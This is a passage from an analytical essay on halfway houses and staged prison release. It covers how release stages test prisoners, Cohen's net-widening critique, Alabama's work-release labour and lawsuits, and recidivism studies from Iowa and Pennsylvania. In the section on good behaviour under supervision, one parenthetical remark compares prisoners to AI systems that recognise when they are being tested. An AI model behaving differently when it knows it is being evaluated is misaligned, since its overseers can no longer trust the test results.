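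The person must also have a real opportunity to fail. If staff hold the gambler's wages and go with him to the shops, he cannot show restraint because he has no chance to gamble. In the example, if 90 percent of both safe and unsafe people passed, the panel would learn nothing from a pass, because the chance that the person was safe would still be 80 percent.

Breaking a rule is useful evidence only if people who break it are more likely to do harm later. Suppose staff start failing people for lateness and untidy rooms, and the new rules fail one in five of those who would otherwise have passed, whether or not they are safe. Those who pass are still 86 percent likely to be safe, but about 22 safe people now fail instead of 8. The stricter rules protect the public only by keeping more people, both safe and unsafe, in prison.

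Finally, the stage has to last long enough for trouble to appear. Suppose the example covers six months, and those who pass spend another six months under the same conditions, with the same pass rates. About 65 safe people and 7 unsafe people get through the whole year, so 90 percent of those who pass are safe. But 15 safe people fail at some point during the year, since even a careful person will eventually miss a train and return late.

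This calculation overstates the value of longer stages because it treats the second six months as a fresh test. If Owen gets through the first six months by avoiding relationships, he can probably get through the next six in the same way. The length of a stage can also exaggerate how much testing has taken place. A panel would learn more from a few difficult weekends at home than from a hundred quiet evenings on the prison site, but with one overnight release every 28 days, Owen would have only six or seven in half a year, and fewer if he must first complete a period of day release.

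### Good behaviour under watch

A stage that resembles freedom carries some of the same dangers. Officials can reduce them by supervising people more closely, but that makes the stage less like full release and so a weaker test of how people will behave after it.

The 2014 policy tried to avoid this problem by confining the test to prison. The Parole Board said that if a panel was not satisfied that the risk was acceptable, testing "should not take place in the community". But people on temporary release from an open prison do go into the community, and much of the useful evidence comes from those trips, so the policy reduces the public's exposure to danger without ending it.

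The difficulty is greatest with prisoners on restricted temporary release. The Parole Board says this scheme covers prisoners with no fixed release date and those whom staff assess as a high risk of serious harm. A governor or deputy governor must decide whether to release them, and staff must consult the police and the probation officer who would supervise them outside. The prison also monitors them more closely while they are out. These precautions are sensible, but they apply to the people whose unwatched behaviour parole panels most need to understand.

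Suppose closer monitoring halves the failure rate among unsafe people in the example, because more of them behave for the duration. Now 80 percent of them pass instead of 60 percent. Only 4 unsafe people break the rules, so the public is safer during the stage. But 72 safe people and 16 unsafe people pass, so someone who passes has about an 82 percent chance of being safe, hardly better than before the stage began.

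Prison staff can lessen this problem by withdrawing supervision in steps. Owen might begin with a day out under close checks, then have an ordinary day out, then a night at his brother's. If his behaviour stays the same as the checks become rarer, the panel has better evidence than it would from a year of constant monitoring. Each step still exposes the public to some risk, and the final step, with no checks at all, comes only when supervision ends.

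Sceptics object that people in these stages behave well because they know someone is watching. A man who intends to offend again can wait until his supervision ends, so completing the stage may reflect patience as much as safety. (Testers of AI systems face a similar problem when a system can recognise a test.) The objection also applies to people who don't intend to reoffend. Owen may sincerely want to stay sober but manage it only because he expects a breath test on Sunday night. In both cases, the record accurately describes how the person behaved under supervision, but that supervision will end.

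Defenders of staged release reply that people who follow the rules for long enough, even if only out of caution at first, may come to do so by habit. After a year of getting up for work, turning down drinks and going home early, Owen may find these things easier than he did at the start. He may also have a job and friends that he does not want to lose.

The reply is plausible, but it changes the argument. If the stage makes Owen safer, it is a treatment as well as a test, and his good record is no longer evidence that he was safe when he arrived. The difference may not matter to a panel deciding whether to release him, but it does matter to a prison service deciding who should enter the stage, because people who are already safe don't need treatment and lose time waiting for it.

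Good conduct during the stage also does not show that habits have formed, since fear of going back to prison would produce the same record. The two can be told apart only after supervision ends, when habits should keep offending down for some time but the effect of surveillance should fade. The short-lived employment gains in MDRC's trials are a reason for caution, although keeping a job depends on employers as well as on habit.

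## The case that intermediate stages extend control

Critics think that a great many people in halfway houses and work-release centres could safely have lived at home. In their view, officials often add a stay in these places to a prison term instead of using it to replace prison, or send people there who would otherwise have gone home. They argue that this results in more official control than before, though in a milder form.

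### Wider nets and a finer mesh

The argument owes most to the sociologist Stanley Cohen. From the mid-1960s people across the political spectrum turned against prisons, and officials in Britain and the United States opened hostels, halfway houses and schemes to keep young offenders out of court. Reformers expected the state to interfere less in people's lives as a result, but Cohen (1979) argued in *The Punitive City* that it was interfering more, in two ways. The new programmes drew in people whom police and courts would once have let go, which he called "widening the net". They also put people already in the system under closer control, which he called "thinning the mesh".

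In one English study he cited, only half the people sentenced to community service would otherwise have gone into custody. Most of the others would probably have received something lighter, such as a fine or ordinary probation. A survey of eleven Californian schemes for diverting young people from court found that 51 percent of the young people were actually diverted. The rest went through more official processing than they would have without the scheme.

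Cohen thought that programmes grew because they looked kind. A judge may not want to send a boy to a reformatory or send him home with nothing, so he uses a pleasant hostel for boys he would once have sent home. Similarly, police officers who could once only drop a case or pursue it may use a diversion scheme for cases they would have dropped.

Most of this evidence concerns teenagers and people awaiting sentence, who might otherwise have stayed free. A prisoner nearing release is already in custody, so the objection has to be different in his case. Supporters sometimes defended halfway houses by saying that their residents reoffended no more than people who went straight home. Cohen found this a curious defence and quoted a reply by another critic, David Greenberg, who argued that a prisoner who must pass through the house to get out experiences both the prison and the house, so it is irrelevant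 that the house is less harsh than the prison. Greenberg's reply works if the prisoner could otherwise have gone home on the day he entered the house, but not if the house let him leave prison months earlier.

Cohen also expected the programmes most likely to replace prison to end up resembling it. If a programme takes people who would otherwise have gone to prison, its managers must satisfy courts and police that it is secure. His example was Fort Des Moines, a 50-bed unit on a former army base in Iowa. It had almost no bars or fences, and residents held ordinary jobs outside. But it had one staff member for every two residents. Staff counted everyone hourly, and a desk officer recorded residents' attitudes as they signed in and out. Each resident waived his privacy so that staff could read other agencies' files on him. The local police received a weekly schedule of where each resident should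 be at each hour. A resident who failed to maintain "a significant level of performance" in his own rehabilitation went straight back to jail.

Cohen judged this at least as intense as the regime in most maximum-security prisons. That exaggerates the loss of liberty, since the residents went out to work every day. The comparison is more plausible for scrutiny, because staff in a prison with high walls have less need to know a man's attitude when he comes in.

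A third part of the argument is that intermediate stages blur the boundary between prison and the community. A prison wall made it obvious who was locked up. Cohen quoted an enthusiast for community correction centres who wrote that the line between being locked up and being free was "purposely indistinct", because staff had to draw it differently for each person. Cohen saw a danger in this, since a young person could end up in custody for missing a therapy group, without having broken any law. Families could become part of the system too. In a scheme in Urbana-Champaign, Illinois, a sixteen-year-old agreed with his parents that he would keep a curfew, make his bed and set the table, and that he would have to cut two inches off his hair if he did badly enough on the curfew.

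Each extra rule placed on people leaving prison is another they can be sent back for breaking, although whether halfway houses actually increase technical violations is a question for outcome studies.

According to lecture slides from the University of Oslo, Cohen's later book *Visions of Social Control* (1985) argues that the movement to empty the prisons turned into net-widening, and that the system acquired a hard end and a soft end. The two ends can support each other. Once hostels exist, officials can justify sending a man to prison more easily by saying that he had his chance in a hostel and failed.

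### What residents report

Cohen admitted there was little evidence about how offenders experienced the new programmes. Researchers who spend long periods among prisoners and former prisoners have since provided some.

Ben Crewe, a Cambridge criminologist, did long fieldwork in a medium-security English prison and interviewed prisoners there. In a 2011 article he proposed the term "tightness" for a kind of control he thought older accounts of prison had missed. Tightness differs from what Cambridge researchers call "depth", which covers security, control and restriction. In a tight system, officers give fewer direct orders and expect prisoners to regulate themselves. Staff write reports on a prisoner's attitudes, and these reports affect when he gets out. Because he can't be sure what will count against him, he monitors himself constantly.

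Suppose Owen, the invented prisoner who attacked two partners after drinking, argues with his brother on a weekend's leave. If he tells staff, they may note that he is open with them or that he still loses his temper at home. He may not find out which until he reads the report for his parole hearing. Crewe studied a closed prison, so tightness is not unique to intermediate stages, but staff have to rely on it more when there are no walls.

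Victor Shammas, a Norwegian sociologist, applied the idea to an open prison. For his master's thesis, *The Pains of Freedom* (Shammas, 2012), he spent three months observing daily life on "Prison Island", which held 115 men. He interviewed fifteen of them and had dozens of conversations with prisoners and staff. Most of the men lived in small wooden houses that they ran themselves, and they farmed, worked in the forest or studied. In a later article, also called *The pains of freedom*, he argues that such conditions produce pains of their own: confusion, anxiety, ambiguity, relative deprivation and the burden of individual responsibility.

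Relative deprivation is perhaps the easiest of these pains to picture. A man on leave eats dinner with his children and then has to go back, so he sees what he is missing, which a man in a closed prison rarely does. Responsibility can hurt because he has only himself to blame if he returns late. These pains come partly from having a real opportunity to fail, which is also what makes a stage useful as a test.

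Shammas's fifteen interviews cannot show how common these feelings are, and they do not show that the men would rather have been in a closed prison. He claims that "soft" imprisonment remains committed to security, control and punishment. *A prison without walls* (Shammas, 2015) reports that Norway keeps about a third of its prisoners in open prisons, so the point applies well beyond one island. *Navigating the ‘pains of freedom’ in open prisons* (2026) continues this line of research, drawing on extensive fieldwork at Leira, another low-security prison in Norway.

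Sociologist Liam Martin lived in an American halfway house for men leaving prison and jail, and published an ethnography of it, *Halfway House*, in 2021. The house offered care, but he found that prison still shaped life there. Men brought habits from prison, and living among other former prisoners could keep those habits alive. This complicates the hope that residents will practise ordinary life, because much of their company comes from prison too.

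Reuben Miller's *Halfway Home*, also from 2021, is about life after prison more than about halfway houses. Miller had been a volunteer chaplain at Chicago's Cook County Jail and had a father and brothers who had been imprisoned. He draws on years of interviewing and observing former prisoners and their families to argue that prison has an "afterlife", in which laws and landlords shut people with a record out of homes and jobs. They then depend on favours from relatives, who take on part of the burden of supervision. His work suggests that closing every halfway house would not by itself make people free. It also weakens the case for programmes that concentrate on changing a resident's attitudes when a landlord's rule keeps him from getting a flat.

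### Outside jobs in Alabama

Critics of work release in Alabama also object that the state or a company profits from work that residents cannot safely refuse. This could be wrong even if an intermediate stage replaced prison for every resident.

The Associated Press (2024) found that more than 500 businesses had leased prisoners from the state in five years. Its reporters, McDowell and Mason, analysed 24 years of the corrections department's monthly reports and more than 83,000 pages of data from a public records request. They found that over 10,000 prisoners had worked a total of 17 million hours outside prison since 2018, for cities and counties as well as companies. Some entries described the workplace too vaguely to classify.

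Prisoners in private jobs earn at least the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and the state takes 40 percent. It also charges $5 a day for the ride to work and $15 a month for laundry. A prisoner who works 40 hours at the minimum wage earns $290, from which the state takes $116, plus $25 for five rides and about $3.50 for laundry. That leaves about $145 before tax, half of what the prisoner earned. The state has taken more than $250 million from prisoners' pay since 2000.

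Many of these workers spend their weekends at home on passes, with no supervision or electronic monitor. Yet in the 2023 fiscal year the parole board refused 3,286 of the 3,583 cases it heard. One of the men it refused had been dead for ten days. A decade earlier the board had granted parole in nearly half of cases, and the rate more than doubled in 2024 after a public outcry. Arthur Ptomey, a cook at a KFC restaurant, complained that teenagers on the till earned more than he did. He lost the job and was then refused parole in 2022, though the order of events does not prove that the complaint was the reason. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Investigative Report Examines Alabama’s Broken Parole System* describes a 68-year-old man who had served ten years for growing marijuana. The board refused him parole even though the boat dealership where he worked enthusiastically supported his release.

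The corrections department's spokeswoman, Kelly Betts, said the programmes are crucial to preparing people for release and that many prisoners prefer a job to a day in a cell. She said a prisoner chooses whether to work and "is not penalized for non-participation". But in 2023 the governor signed an order allowing the department to revoke good-time credits, which shorten a sentence, for "refusing to work". Four prisoners who later challenged the system in court said it had punished them for refusing work, being late, losing a job or complaining about unsafe conditions.

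Alabama may have legitimate reasons for letting people work outside prison while refusing them parole. It chooses outside workers mainly by their conduct in prison, so even someone serving life without parole can qualify, whereas a parole board may give more weight to the crime. Some people may also be less safe once they no longer have to return every night, though that is harder to believe of those the state already sends home unmonitored at weekends.

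An outside job also does not prove that officials judged someone carefully. McDowell and Mason describe Jake Jones, whom the department let drive other prisoners to work unsupervised. He had once escaped and had failed two drug and alcohol tests in custody. A passenger said that Jones told the men in the van he was drunk. The van later hit a tree at an estimated 67 miles an hour, and two men died. The department said that Jones met all its criteria for drivers and had passed a test two days before. Work release is not a reliable route to freedom whether the department selects well or badly. If it selects well, the parole board is ignoring useful evidence about who is ready to leave. If it selects badly, the demand for workers may be endangering prisoners and the public.

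### The Alabama lawsuits

In December 2023 ten current and former prisoners, joined by labour unions, sued state officials, local governments and companies in federal court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Council v. Ivey*, they alleged a conspiracy to keep people in prison for their labour that broke trafficking and racketeering laws. They also said the parole board ignored its own risk guidelines and denied parole to Black prisoners disproportionately. In June 2024 the judge declined to order changes before trial, though he acknowledged that the plaintiffs had "articulated valid constitutional theories", according to the Alabama Political Reporter's *Plaintiffs in Alabama forced labor suit react to court order* (2024). He dismissed the complaint in March 2025 but let them file a new one, and they did so in May. The defendants asked him to dismiss that one too.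 The Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing after a hearing in October 2025.

A separate case in the state courts concerned only the punishments. The prisoners asked for no money, according to the Alabama Political Reporter (2025). They relied on a 2022 amendment to Alabama's constitution, in which voters removed the words that had allowed involuntary servitude as punishment for a crime. The State of Alabama argued in its *State's Response Brief* (2024) that no court could hear the claims because the state was immune from suit and the prisoners lacked standing.

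The Alabama Court of Civil Appeals ruled against the prisoners on December 19, 2025, on different grounds. In *Stanley v. Ivey*, Judge Fridy (2025) assumed that their allegations were true but held that they did not amount to involuntary servitude. He used the US Supreme Court's 1988 definition, which requires that the victim work because of physical force, the threat of it, or coercion through the law. Losing good-time credits did not qualify, because they are a privilege in Alabama and losing them is not a new conviction or sentence. Solitary confinement did not qualify either. The Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents the prisoners, said they would continue to fight.

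The ruling determines what a phrase in the state constitution means in that court, but it does not resolve the moral objection, which is about whether someone who faces solitary confinement for refusing a shift has made a free choice.

Another lawsuit followed in November 2026, when Carlos Anderson sued prison officers, alleging that they had violated his freedom of speech. He had worked at a Hyundai parts supplier on work release and told a *New York Times* reporter that prisoners had no real choice about such jobs. His lawyers say in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Alabama Man Sues Prison Officials Who Punished Him For Speaking to Press* (2026) that a lieutenant showed him the published article, told him he had "messed up" and issued a citation that led to thirty days of unpaid work.

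Alabama has also agreed to settle a 2020 federal lawsuit over violence and other conditions in its prisons. The proposed deal requires reforms but provides no independent monitor, according to the Associated Press' *Alabama Prison Conditions Lawsuit* (2026). These conditions affect work release because prisoners who refuse outside jobs risk a transfer to a more dangerous prison. If the reforms make those prisons safer, the threat of transfer will put less pressure on prisoners to accept the jobs.

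### Who gains from a full bed

Paying operators for each occupied bed can give them a reason to keep people. Some Alabama counties run their own work-release programmes, sometimes through non-profit organisations. McDowell and Mason report that these programmes get about $10 a day for each person they house, and that prisoners also pay them fees for things such as compulsory drug tests.

A hypothetical halfway house with 100 beds illustrates the incentive. The government pays it $100 a night for each occupied bed. Rent and staff cost $8,000 a night regardless of occupancy, and food and laundry cost another $10 per resident.

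| Occupied beds | Income | Costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 profit |
| 90 | $9,000 | $8,900 | $100 profit |
| 85 | $8,500 | $8,850 | $350 loss |

Fifteen empty beds turn a healthy profit into a loss. If staff send a resident home two weeks early and nobody takes his place, the house loses $1,260. Even a manager who is not greedy may therefore find reasons why a resident who is ready to leave would benefit from another two weeks.

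The incentive matters only if the operator can influence how long people stay and cannot fill an empty bed at once. An operator with a waiting list loses almost no income by sending one resident home. The same payment can also benefit prisoners, since an operator with empty beds wants the prison service to send people out sooner. The arrangement is most worrying when the operator's staff advise on who is ready for home confinement and the house has beds to spare. Paying part of the fee for capacity, or paying the same for a resident who has moved home, would weaken the incentive.

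Cohen noticed a related problem with charities. A private agency that begins as an independent helper comes to depend on the courts for referrals and money, and may change whom it accepts to suit the courts. This can happen to a charity that runs a halfway house because, although it has no shareholders, it still needs money for rent.

Alabama's financial incentive is real but easy to overstate. The 40 percent deducted from a full-time minimum wage comes to about $6,000 a year, probably much less than it costs to keep someone in custody. The federal plaintiffs put the annual benefit of all prison labour at about $450 million, but that includes the wages Alabama saves by having prisoners maintain its prisons and work for public agencies. The parole board is also separate from the department that collects the deductions. A financial motive for refusing parole is plausible, but the plaintiffs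 have not yet proved it in court.

### The choice between a cell and a job

Defenders reply that a halfway house is freer than the cell it replaces, and that prisoners ask to go there. Cohen largely agreed. He thought most offenders would prefer the new programmes to prison, and that some of the programmes were real alternatives to it, more humane and less intrusive. He insisted that nobody should ignore these possibilities "for a minute", whatever the overall effect on the system.

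Some residents are grateful. Matthew Smith, who has a history of drug addiction, worked at a poultry plant through one of Alabama's county programmes. He told the Associated Press that it taught him to get up and go to work every day. A critic who describes his months there only as exploitation leaves out the benefit he saw in them.

However, a prisoner who chooses a halfway house over a cell might still have preferred to go home, and his choice does not show that the house's rules are fair. Bad prisons also make almost any alternative attractive. In 2023 and the first half of 2024, a prisoner died in Alabama's prisons nearly every day. In 2015 Braxton Moon, a 21-year-old prisoner, worked beside a highway for $2 a day and was terrified by how close the cars came. When his mother begged him to stop, he told her it was better than being locked up all the time. Two weeks later a lorry killed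 him. His choice was probably sincere, but it is poor evidence that the job was acceptable.

The reply does not apply at all to probationers who would otherwise have lived at home.

### Reform or abolition

Most critics in Alabama want to change work release, not end it. McDowell and Mason found few prisoners' advocates who would abolish outside jobs. The advocates want fair wages, the same protections as other workers and the right to refuse without punishment. Each prisoner in *Stanley v. Ivey* said they wanted to work for an outside employer. A reformer who accepts Cohen's analysis might go further and limit halfway houses to people who would otherwise be in prison, give each resident a fixed leaving date, and stop returning people to custody for minor breaches.

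Other critics would do away with partial custody altogether. They can take their standard from Cressey and McDermott, quoted by Cohen, who looked for "true" diversion in California and found very little. The two researchers wrote that a young person who had really left the system was free to tell the official diverting him to go to hell. By that standard, Owen should be able to leave a hostel or refuse a counsellor without anyone sending him back to prison. He could still have a room and a job, but only as services he had chosen to accept.

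Abolitionists also distrust reform itself. The Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen argued in the 1970s that improvements can make prisons easier to defend and so help them last. He favoured changes that removed part of the system over changes that made it work better. On this view, a well-run halfway house with fair wages could do more to preserve imprisonment than a bad one.

Closing halfway houses could hurt prisoners if abolitionists are wrong about what officials would do next. If officials sent the residents home, they would be freer, although some might turn down help they needed. If officials instead kept them in prison until their sentences ended, they would lose months of partial freedom. Reformers have an easier case because it does not depend on this prediction. A resident is better off if he can refuse a dangerous shift without losing his release date.

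## Whether halfway houses reduce returns to prison, and for whom

Supporters expect the help that halfway houses provide to keep residents from returning to prison, while critics expect the closer supervision to send more of them back. Most studies compare residents with people who went straight from prison to ordinary parole, not with people who stayed in prison.

### Two reviews of nine studies

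Jennifer Wong and her colleagues in Canada have reviewed this research twice and reached different conclusions. In *Halfway Out* (2018), they pooled nine studies and judged halfway houses effective, with a log odds ratio of 0.236 in the houses' favour. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 people in the comparison group reoffended, about 44 of every 100 residents would. In the update, *The Effects of Halfway Houses on Criminal Recidivism* (2025), Wong, Neilsen and colleagues again pooled nine studies but found no difference in arrests, convictions or incarceration.

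Both reviews cover nine studies, but at least one study must differ between them. The first review included a study of a halfway-in programme, which takes people as an alternative to prison. The update covers only houses that people enter after release, according to *Halfway houses do not reduce recidivism*, a summary of it by the John Howard Society of Canada, a charity. The update has six results for arrest, five for conviction and six for incarceration, compared with five, four and five in the first review.

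The reviewers' main finding in 2018 combined all three outcomes in one figure, although the result for conviction alone was not statistically significant. In 2025 they reported each outcome separately.

The first result was probably less certain than it looked. Its margin of error was very narrow, equivalent to between 43 and 45 residents reoffending out of 100. But the College of Policing counts six studies with a significant reduction in reoffending, two with no significant effect and one with a significant increase. Such a narrow margin usually comes from a calculation that assumes every study measured the same underlying effect. If some houses reduce reoffending and others increase it, a calculation that allowed for this would have given a much wider range.

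Finally, the studies with weaker designs found larger benefits. Selection bias would produce this pattern if the people officials sent to halfway houses were already likely to do well. Replacing even one weak study with a stronger one could therefore have lowered the average. It is unclear how much of the change came from new studies and how much from new calculations, but the 2018 result was fragile enough for either to matter.

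The 2025 result does not prove that halfway houses have no effect. The effects of good and bad houses could cancel out, and the reviewers found little evidence about what successful houses do differently. They also note that officials may send higher-risk people to halfway houses, and that staff there may detect more violations. Either would make the houses look worse than they are.

In the first review, programmes with mostly white residents appeared to reduce reoffending, while those with mostly ethnic minority residents may have increased it. The review compared programmes rather than residents of the same house, and the programmes with mostly ethnic minority residents may have been in places with fewer jobs or more policing. The finding therefore warrants further study but is not a basis for deciding whom to admit.

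### Random case managers in Iowa

The strongest single study, *Halfway Home?* by the economist Logan Lee (2023), uses Iowa's random assignment of prisoners to case managers, who have a large say in whether someone goes from prison to parole or to a halfway house. Iowa calls the halfway house option work release, and Lee calls it residential housing.

Lee first calculated how often each manager recommended a halfway house, including only the 61 managers who had handled at least 50 releases, for a total of 7,309 releases. A manager near the strict end sent about 25% of people to a halfway house, compared with about 47% for one near the generous end. He then compared people whose managers had started working with them at the same prison in the same year, and divided the difference in returns to prison by the difference in placements, as in the earlier example of generous and strict managers.

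The estimates in Lee's online appendix were as follows.

| Time since leaving prison | Share of everyone who had returned | Estimated effect of the halfway house | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11.2% | +14.4 points | 4.8 |
| 8 months | 15.3% | +13.6 points | 5.5 |
| 10 months | 19.3% | +10.6 points | 5.8 |
| 1 year | 23.5% | +3.8 points | 5.2 |
| 2 years | 37.3% | +5.2 points | 4.8 |
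| 3 years | 44.6% | +8.5 points | 5.1 |

The standard error measures how far an estimate might be off by chance, and the true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. At six months, that range is a rise of 5 to 24 points, which is clear evidence of harm. At three years, it runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 19. An increase is still more likely than a decrease, but there may be no effect.

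Much of the early gap in return rates had closed by the end of the first year, as more people on parole went back to prison. Some halfway house residents may therefore have gone back sooner than they otherwise would have, not more often, though an earlier return still matters to the person sent back. The gap then appears to widen again, but the changes after the first year are small enough to be due to chance.

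Lee also separated returns by their cause. Over three years, halfway houses raised returns for technical violations by 14.4 points, with a standard error of 5.1. (This matches the six-month figure for all returns by coincidence.) Returns for new crimes fell by 6.3 points, but the standard error was 5.3, so the fall could easily be chance. When Lee changed the minimum number of cases a manager needed to be included in the analysis, the rise in technical returns stayed between 11 and 15 points.

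The apparent fall in new crimes is hard to interpret because Lee counted only one cause of return to prison for each person. If staff send a resident back for a failed drug test in month two, he cannot also return for a burglary in month ten. Some of the fall may therefore reflect people who were already back in prison when they would otherwise have committed a new crime.

Some of the people who returned to prison on technical grounds may have committed new crimes. Campbell and Lee (2025) mention in *A Second Chance at Schooling?*, a later paper on Iowa, that parole officers sometimes treat new crimes as violations to avoid the cost of a trial.

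Violent crime is the exception to the general pattern. Lee reports that halfway houses reduced returns to prison for drug and public order crimes but increased them for violent crimes. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Transitional housing and recidivism* (2023), he called this increase large and statistically significant. He said it surprised him, although he had expected more technical violations because residents have more opportunities to fail.

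The buildings may be part of the reason. Lee describes the average Iowa halfway house as something like a high-security college dormitory, with 80 to 100 residents and about four people to a small room. Crowding could make residents more violent. The police could also learn of more of the violence, because staff may report fights that nobody would report in a private flat.

Lee's estimates would be wrong if managers who favour halfway houses also prepared people for release differently. The method also assumes that a manager who is generous overall is not unusually strict with some kinds of people. Lee tested this assumption in four ways and found no clear sign that it was wrong, although one test came fairly close.

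Lee's estimate applies only to people whose placement depended on which manager they had. He thinks Iowa should use these houses less but not close them, because some people probably need them.

### Prison courses and closer supervision

Campbell and Lee (2025) faced the same problem when studying prison education, because motivated prisoners are more likely to enrol. They followed 22,478 releases from Iowa prisons between 2014 and 2018, and used the timing of courses to address the problem. Two people may serve similar sentences in the same prison, but one arrives just before a course term starts and the other just after. The first has more chances to take a course, for reasons unrelated to his character.

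Taking courses increased returns for technical violations within three years by 3.4 percentage points and had no significant effect on new crimes. Campbell and Lee doubt that the courses themselves did harm, because people who took them were 14 percent more likely to go to a halfway house, where the risk of being sent back to prison was higher. When Campbell and Lee accounted for the type of release, the link between courses and returns disappeared.

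Prison staff told the researchers that case managers see a halfway house as help, not punishment, and regard education, especially at college level, as a sign that a prisoner will benefit from structure. The parole board almost always follows the case managers' recommendations. A prisoner who pursues an education, as reformers hope he will, could therefore impress his case manager and end up under rules that make him more likely to go back to prison.

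Disciplinary records are another possible route. People received more citations for non-violent misconduct after starting their first course, perhaps because they had more chances to break rules or because some officers resented their free education. Managers may have read those citations as a sign that the person needed more structure after release. Campbell and Lee call this part of their account speculative.

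Their explanation also calls for some caution because people were not randomly assigned to a type of release. Managers may have sent people to halfway houses for reasons that also made them more likely to break rules, in which case accounting for the type of release can mislead. The paper supports Lee's earlier finding but does not independently confirm it, because the two studies cover the same state and share an author.

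### Arrests and returns in Pennsylvania

*Recidivism Report 2013*, published by Pennsylvania's prison service (Bell, Bucklen and colleagues, 2013), compared people paroled to halfway houses, which the state calls community corrections centres, with people paroled straight home. The result depends heavily on the measure. The table shows outcomes within three years for people released in 2008 and 2009. "Either" means the person was arrested, went back to prison, or both.

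| Where people went on parole | Arrested | Returned to prison | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight home | 48.1% | 44.0% | 59.7% |
| All centres | 47.1% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| State-run centres | 42.5% | 53.3% | 67.5% |
| Renewal (2 centres) | 29.1% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| CEC (4 centres) | 51.6% | 51.6% | 67.2% |
| Gateway (4 centres) | 51.5% | 56.1% | 71.2% |

Police arrested people paroled to a centre at almost the same rate as people paroled home, but the centre group went back to prison much more often. The contrast was sharper for people released in 2010 and 2011. Within a year, police had arrested 17.7 percent of the centre group and 21.1 percent of the home group, but 33.5 percent of the centre group were back in prison, compared with 22.5 percent of the home group.

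The choice of measure also changes which contractor looks best. Renewal had by far the lowest arrest rate, while CEC had the highest arrest rate but the lowest rate of return to prison. Some of this is probably noise, since Renewal's percentages suggest that its group had only 55 people.

Part of the gap between people released to centres and people released home reflects who was sent to each. When Bell and colleagues adjusted for age, race, criminal record and risk score, the difference in the "either" column fell from 7 points to 4.5. If the parole board sent people to centres because they had no home, the centres may not have caused the remaining difference either.

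Bell and colleagues also considered whether the centres simply caught more violations because they watched residents more closely. They reasoned that if staff found and removed the riskiest residents early, those who remained should do better later. So they looked only at people who had gone six months without an arrest or a return to prison. By three years, 53 percent of those from centres had been arrested or sent back to prison, compared with 52 percent of those who had gone home.

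This result suggests that the centres did not do much lasting harm to the people who got through them, but it gives less reason to think they brought lasting benefits. More of the centre group had already dropped out of the comparison by six months, so if staff had removed the riskiest people, the rest should have done better than the parolees at home. One group that did do better was people who had spent three to six months in a centre. By the end of the first year, 15 percent of them had been arrested or sent back, against 18 percent of those who went home. But length of stay was not random, and this was one of several comparisons.

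Results also varied widely between centres. Only about a quarter of them had a lower one-year rate of arrest or return to prison than people who went home. However, Bell and colleagues included every centre with more than ten parolees, and rates based on so few people can differ widely by chance. If 40 percent of residents are typically arrested or returned, a centre with 12 residents could easily have two such cases one year and seven the next, even if its work stayed the same.

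### Paying for results

Pennsylvania responded by paying contractors partly for what happened after residents left. Under the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections' *PA DOC recidivism performance measures for private halfway houses 2013*, each centre has a baseline based on past rates of rearrest and return to custody. Centres with mostly low-risk residents have one baseline, those with mostly high-risk residents have another, and the rest have a third. A centre that does better than the normal range around its baseline earns a rise of 0.5 or 1 percent in its daily rate for a year. A centre that does worse gets a warning, and the state may cancel its contract if it does worse again in the next period.

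The department announced in *Performance-Based Contracts Continue to Positively Affect Recidivism* (2015) that recidivism at the contracted centres had fallen by 11.3 percent in the year to June 2015. Six of the 42 centres earned a bonus and one received a warning. *Repurpose for Results*, a summary by the policy group Results for America, lists further falls of 16 and 11 percent in the next two years. Together the three falls would cut the rate by about a third.

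Chance could account for most of the bonuses. The normal range extends one standard deviation either side of the average, and in a bell-shaped distribution about one centre in six falls below that range by chance. That would be about seven of the 42 centres, and six earned a bonus. But about seven should also have been above the range by chance, and only one was, so something had probably improved, at least on this measure.

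The contracts may not have been responsible. The department had no comparison group, and lawmakers changed the centre system in other ways at about the same time. The one-year arrest rate among people leaving prison for the centres had also been falling before the contracts began, from 25.4 percent for those released in 2005 and 2006 to 17.7 percent for those released in 2010 and 2011.

More seriously, the contracts count only people whom the centre has successfully discharged. Suppose 100 residents complete their stay and 30 of them are arrested or returned to custody within the next six months, a rate of 30 percent. If staff instead send the ten residents who seem most likely to fail back to prison before they complete their stay, and six of those ten would have been among the 30, then 24 of the remaining 90 fail and the rate falls to about 27 percent. The centre's score improves even though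 the total who fail or are sent back rises from 30 to 34.

The centre could also improve its score by choosing its residents. A centre where 51 percent of residents are high-risk has the same baseline as one where 90 percent are, so it has a reason to keep that share just above half. The state follows people for only three to six months after discharge, so it rewards contractors as much for delaying trouble past that point as for preventing it.

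The bonus could also easily be too small to outweigh the old incentive to keep beds full. For the hypothetical 100-bed house described earlier, a 1 percent rise in the nightly rate of $100 per bed would bring in up to $36,500 a year. The house lost $1,260 whenever a resident left two weeks early and nobody replaced him, so about 29 such departures would cancel the bonus. In 2018, five years after the contracts began, a critic quoted in Public News Service's *Private Community-Corrections Centers Failing to Rehabilitate* still argued that high recidivism helped keep private centres full.

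The system is still large. At the end of 2025, 2,721 people were living in the state's centres, compared with 29,346 on parole, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections' *Budget Testimony 2026-27* (2026).

### High-risk and low-risk residents

Many researchers think that halfway houses fail partly because officials send the wrong people to them. Under the risk principle, intensive programmes should go to people at high risk of reoffending, because they have the most to gain. A low-risk person may already have a job, a steady partner and law-abiding friends. If a parole board sends him to a halfway house, he may lose the job, see less of his partner and share a room with someone who still commits crimes.

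The best-known evidence on halfway houses comes from evaluations of residential programmes in Ohio by Edward Latessa, Christopher Lowenkamp and their colleagues, published in 2002, 2005 and 2010. On average, high-risk people did better in the programmes than similar people elsewhere, while low-risk people gained little or did worse. Results varied widely between programmes, and some had poor results even with high-risk residents, so selecting the right residents is not enough if the programme itself is bad.

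The 2005 study may exaggerate this pattern because it compared people who completed a programme with people who had not been in one. Suppose a halfway house has no effect, and 50 of its 100 high-risk residents will reoffend regardless. If 40 residents drop out or are expelled, and 28 of them reoffend, then 22 of the 60 who finish will reoffend. The house would appear to have cut reoffending from 50 percent to 37 percent.

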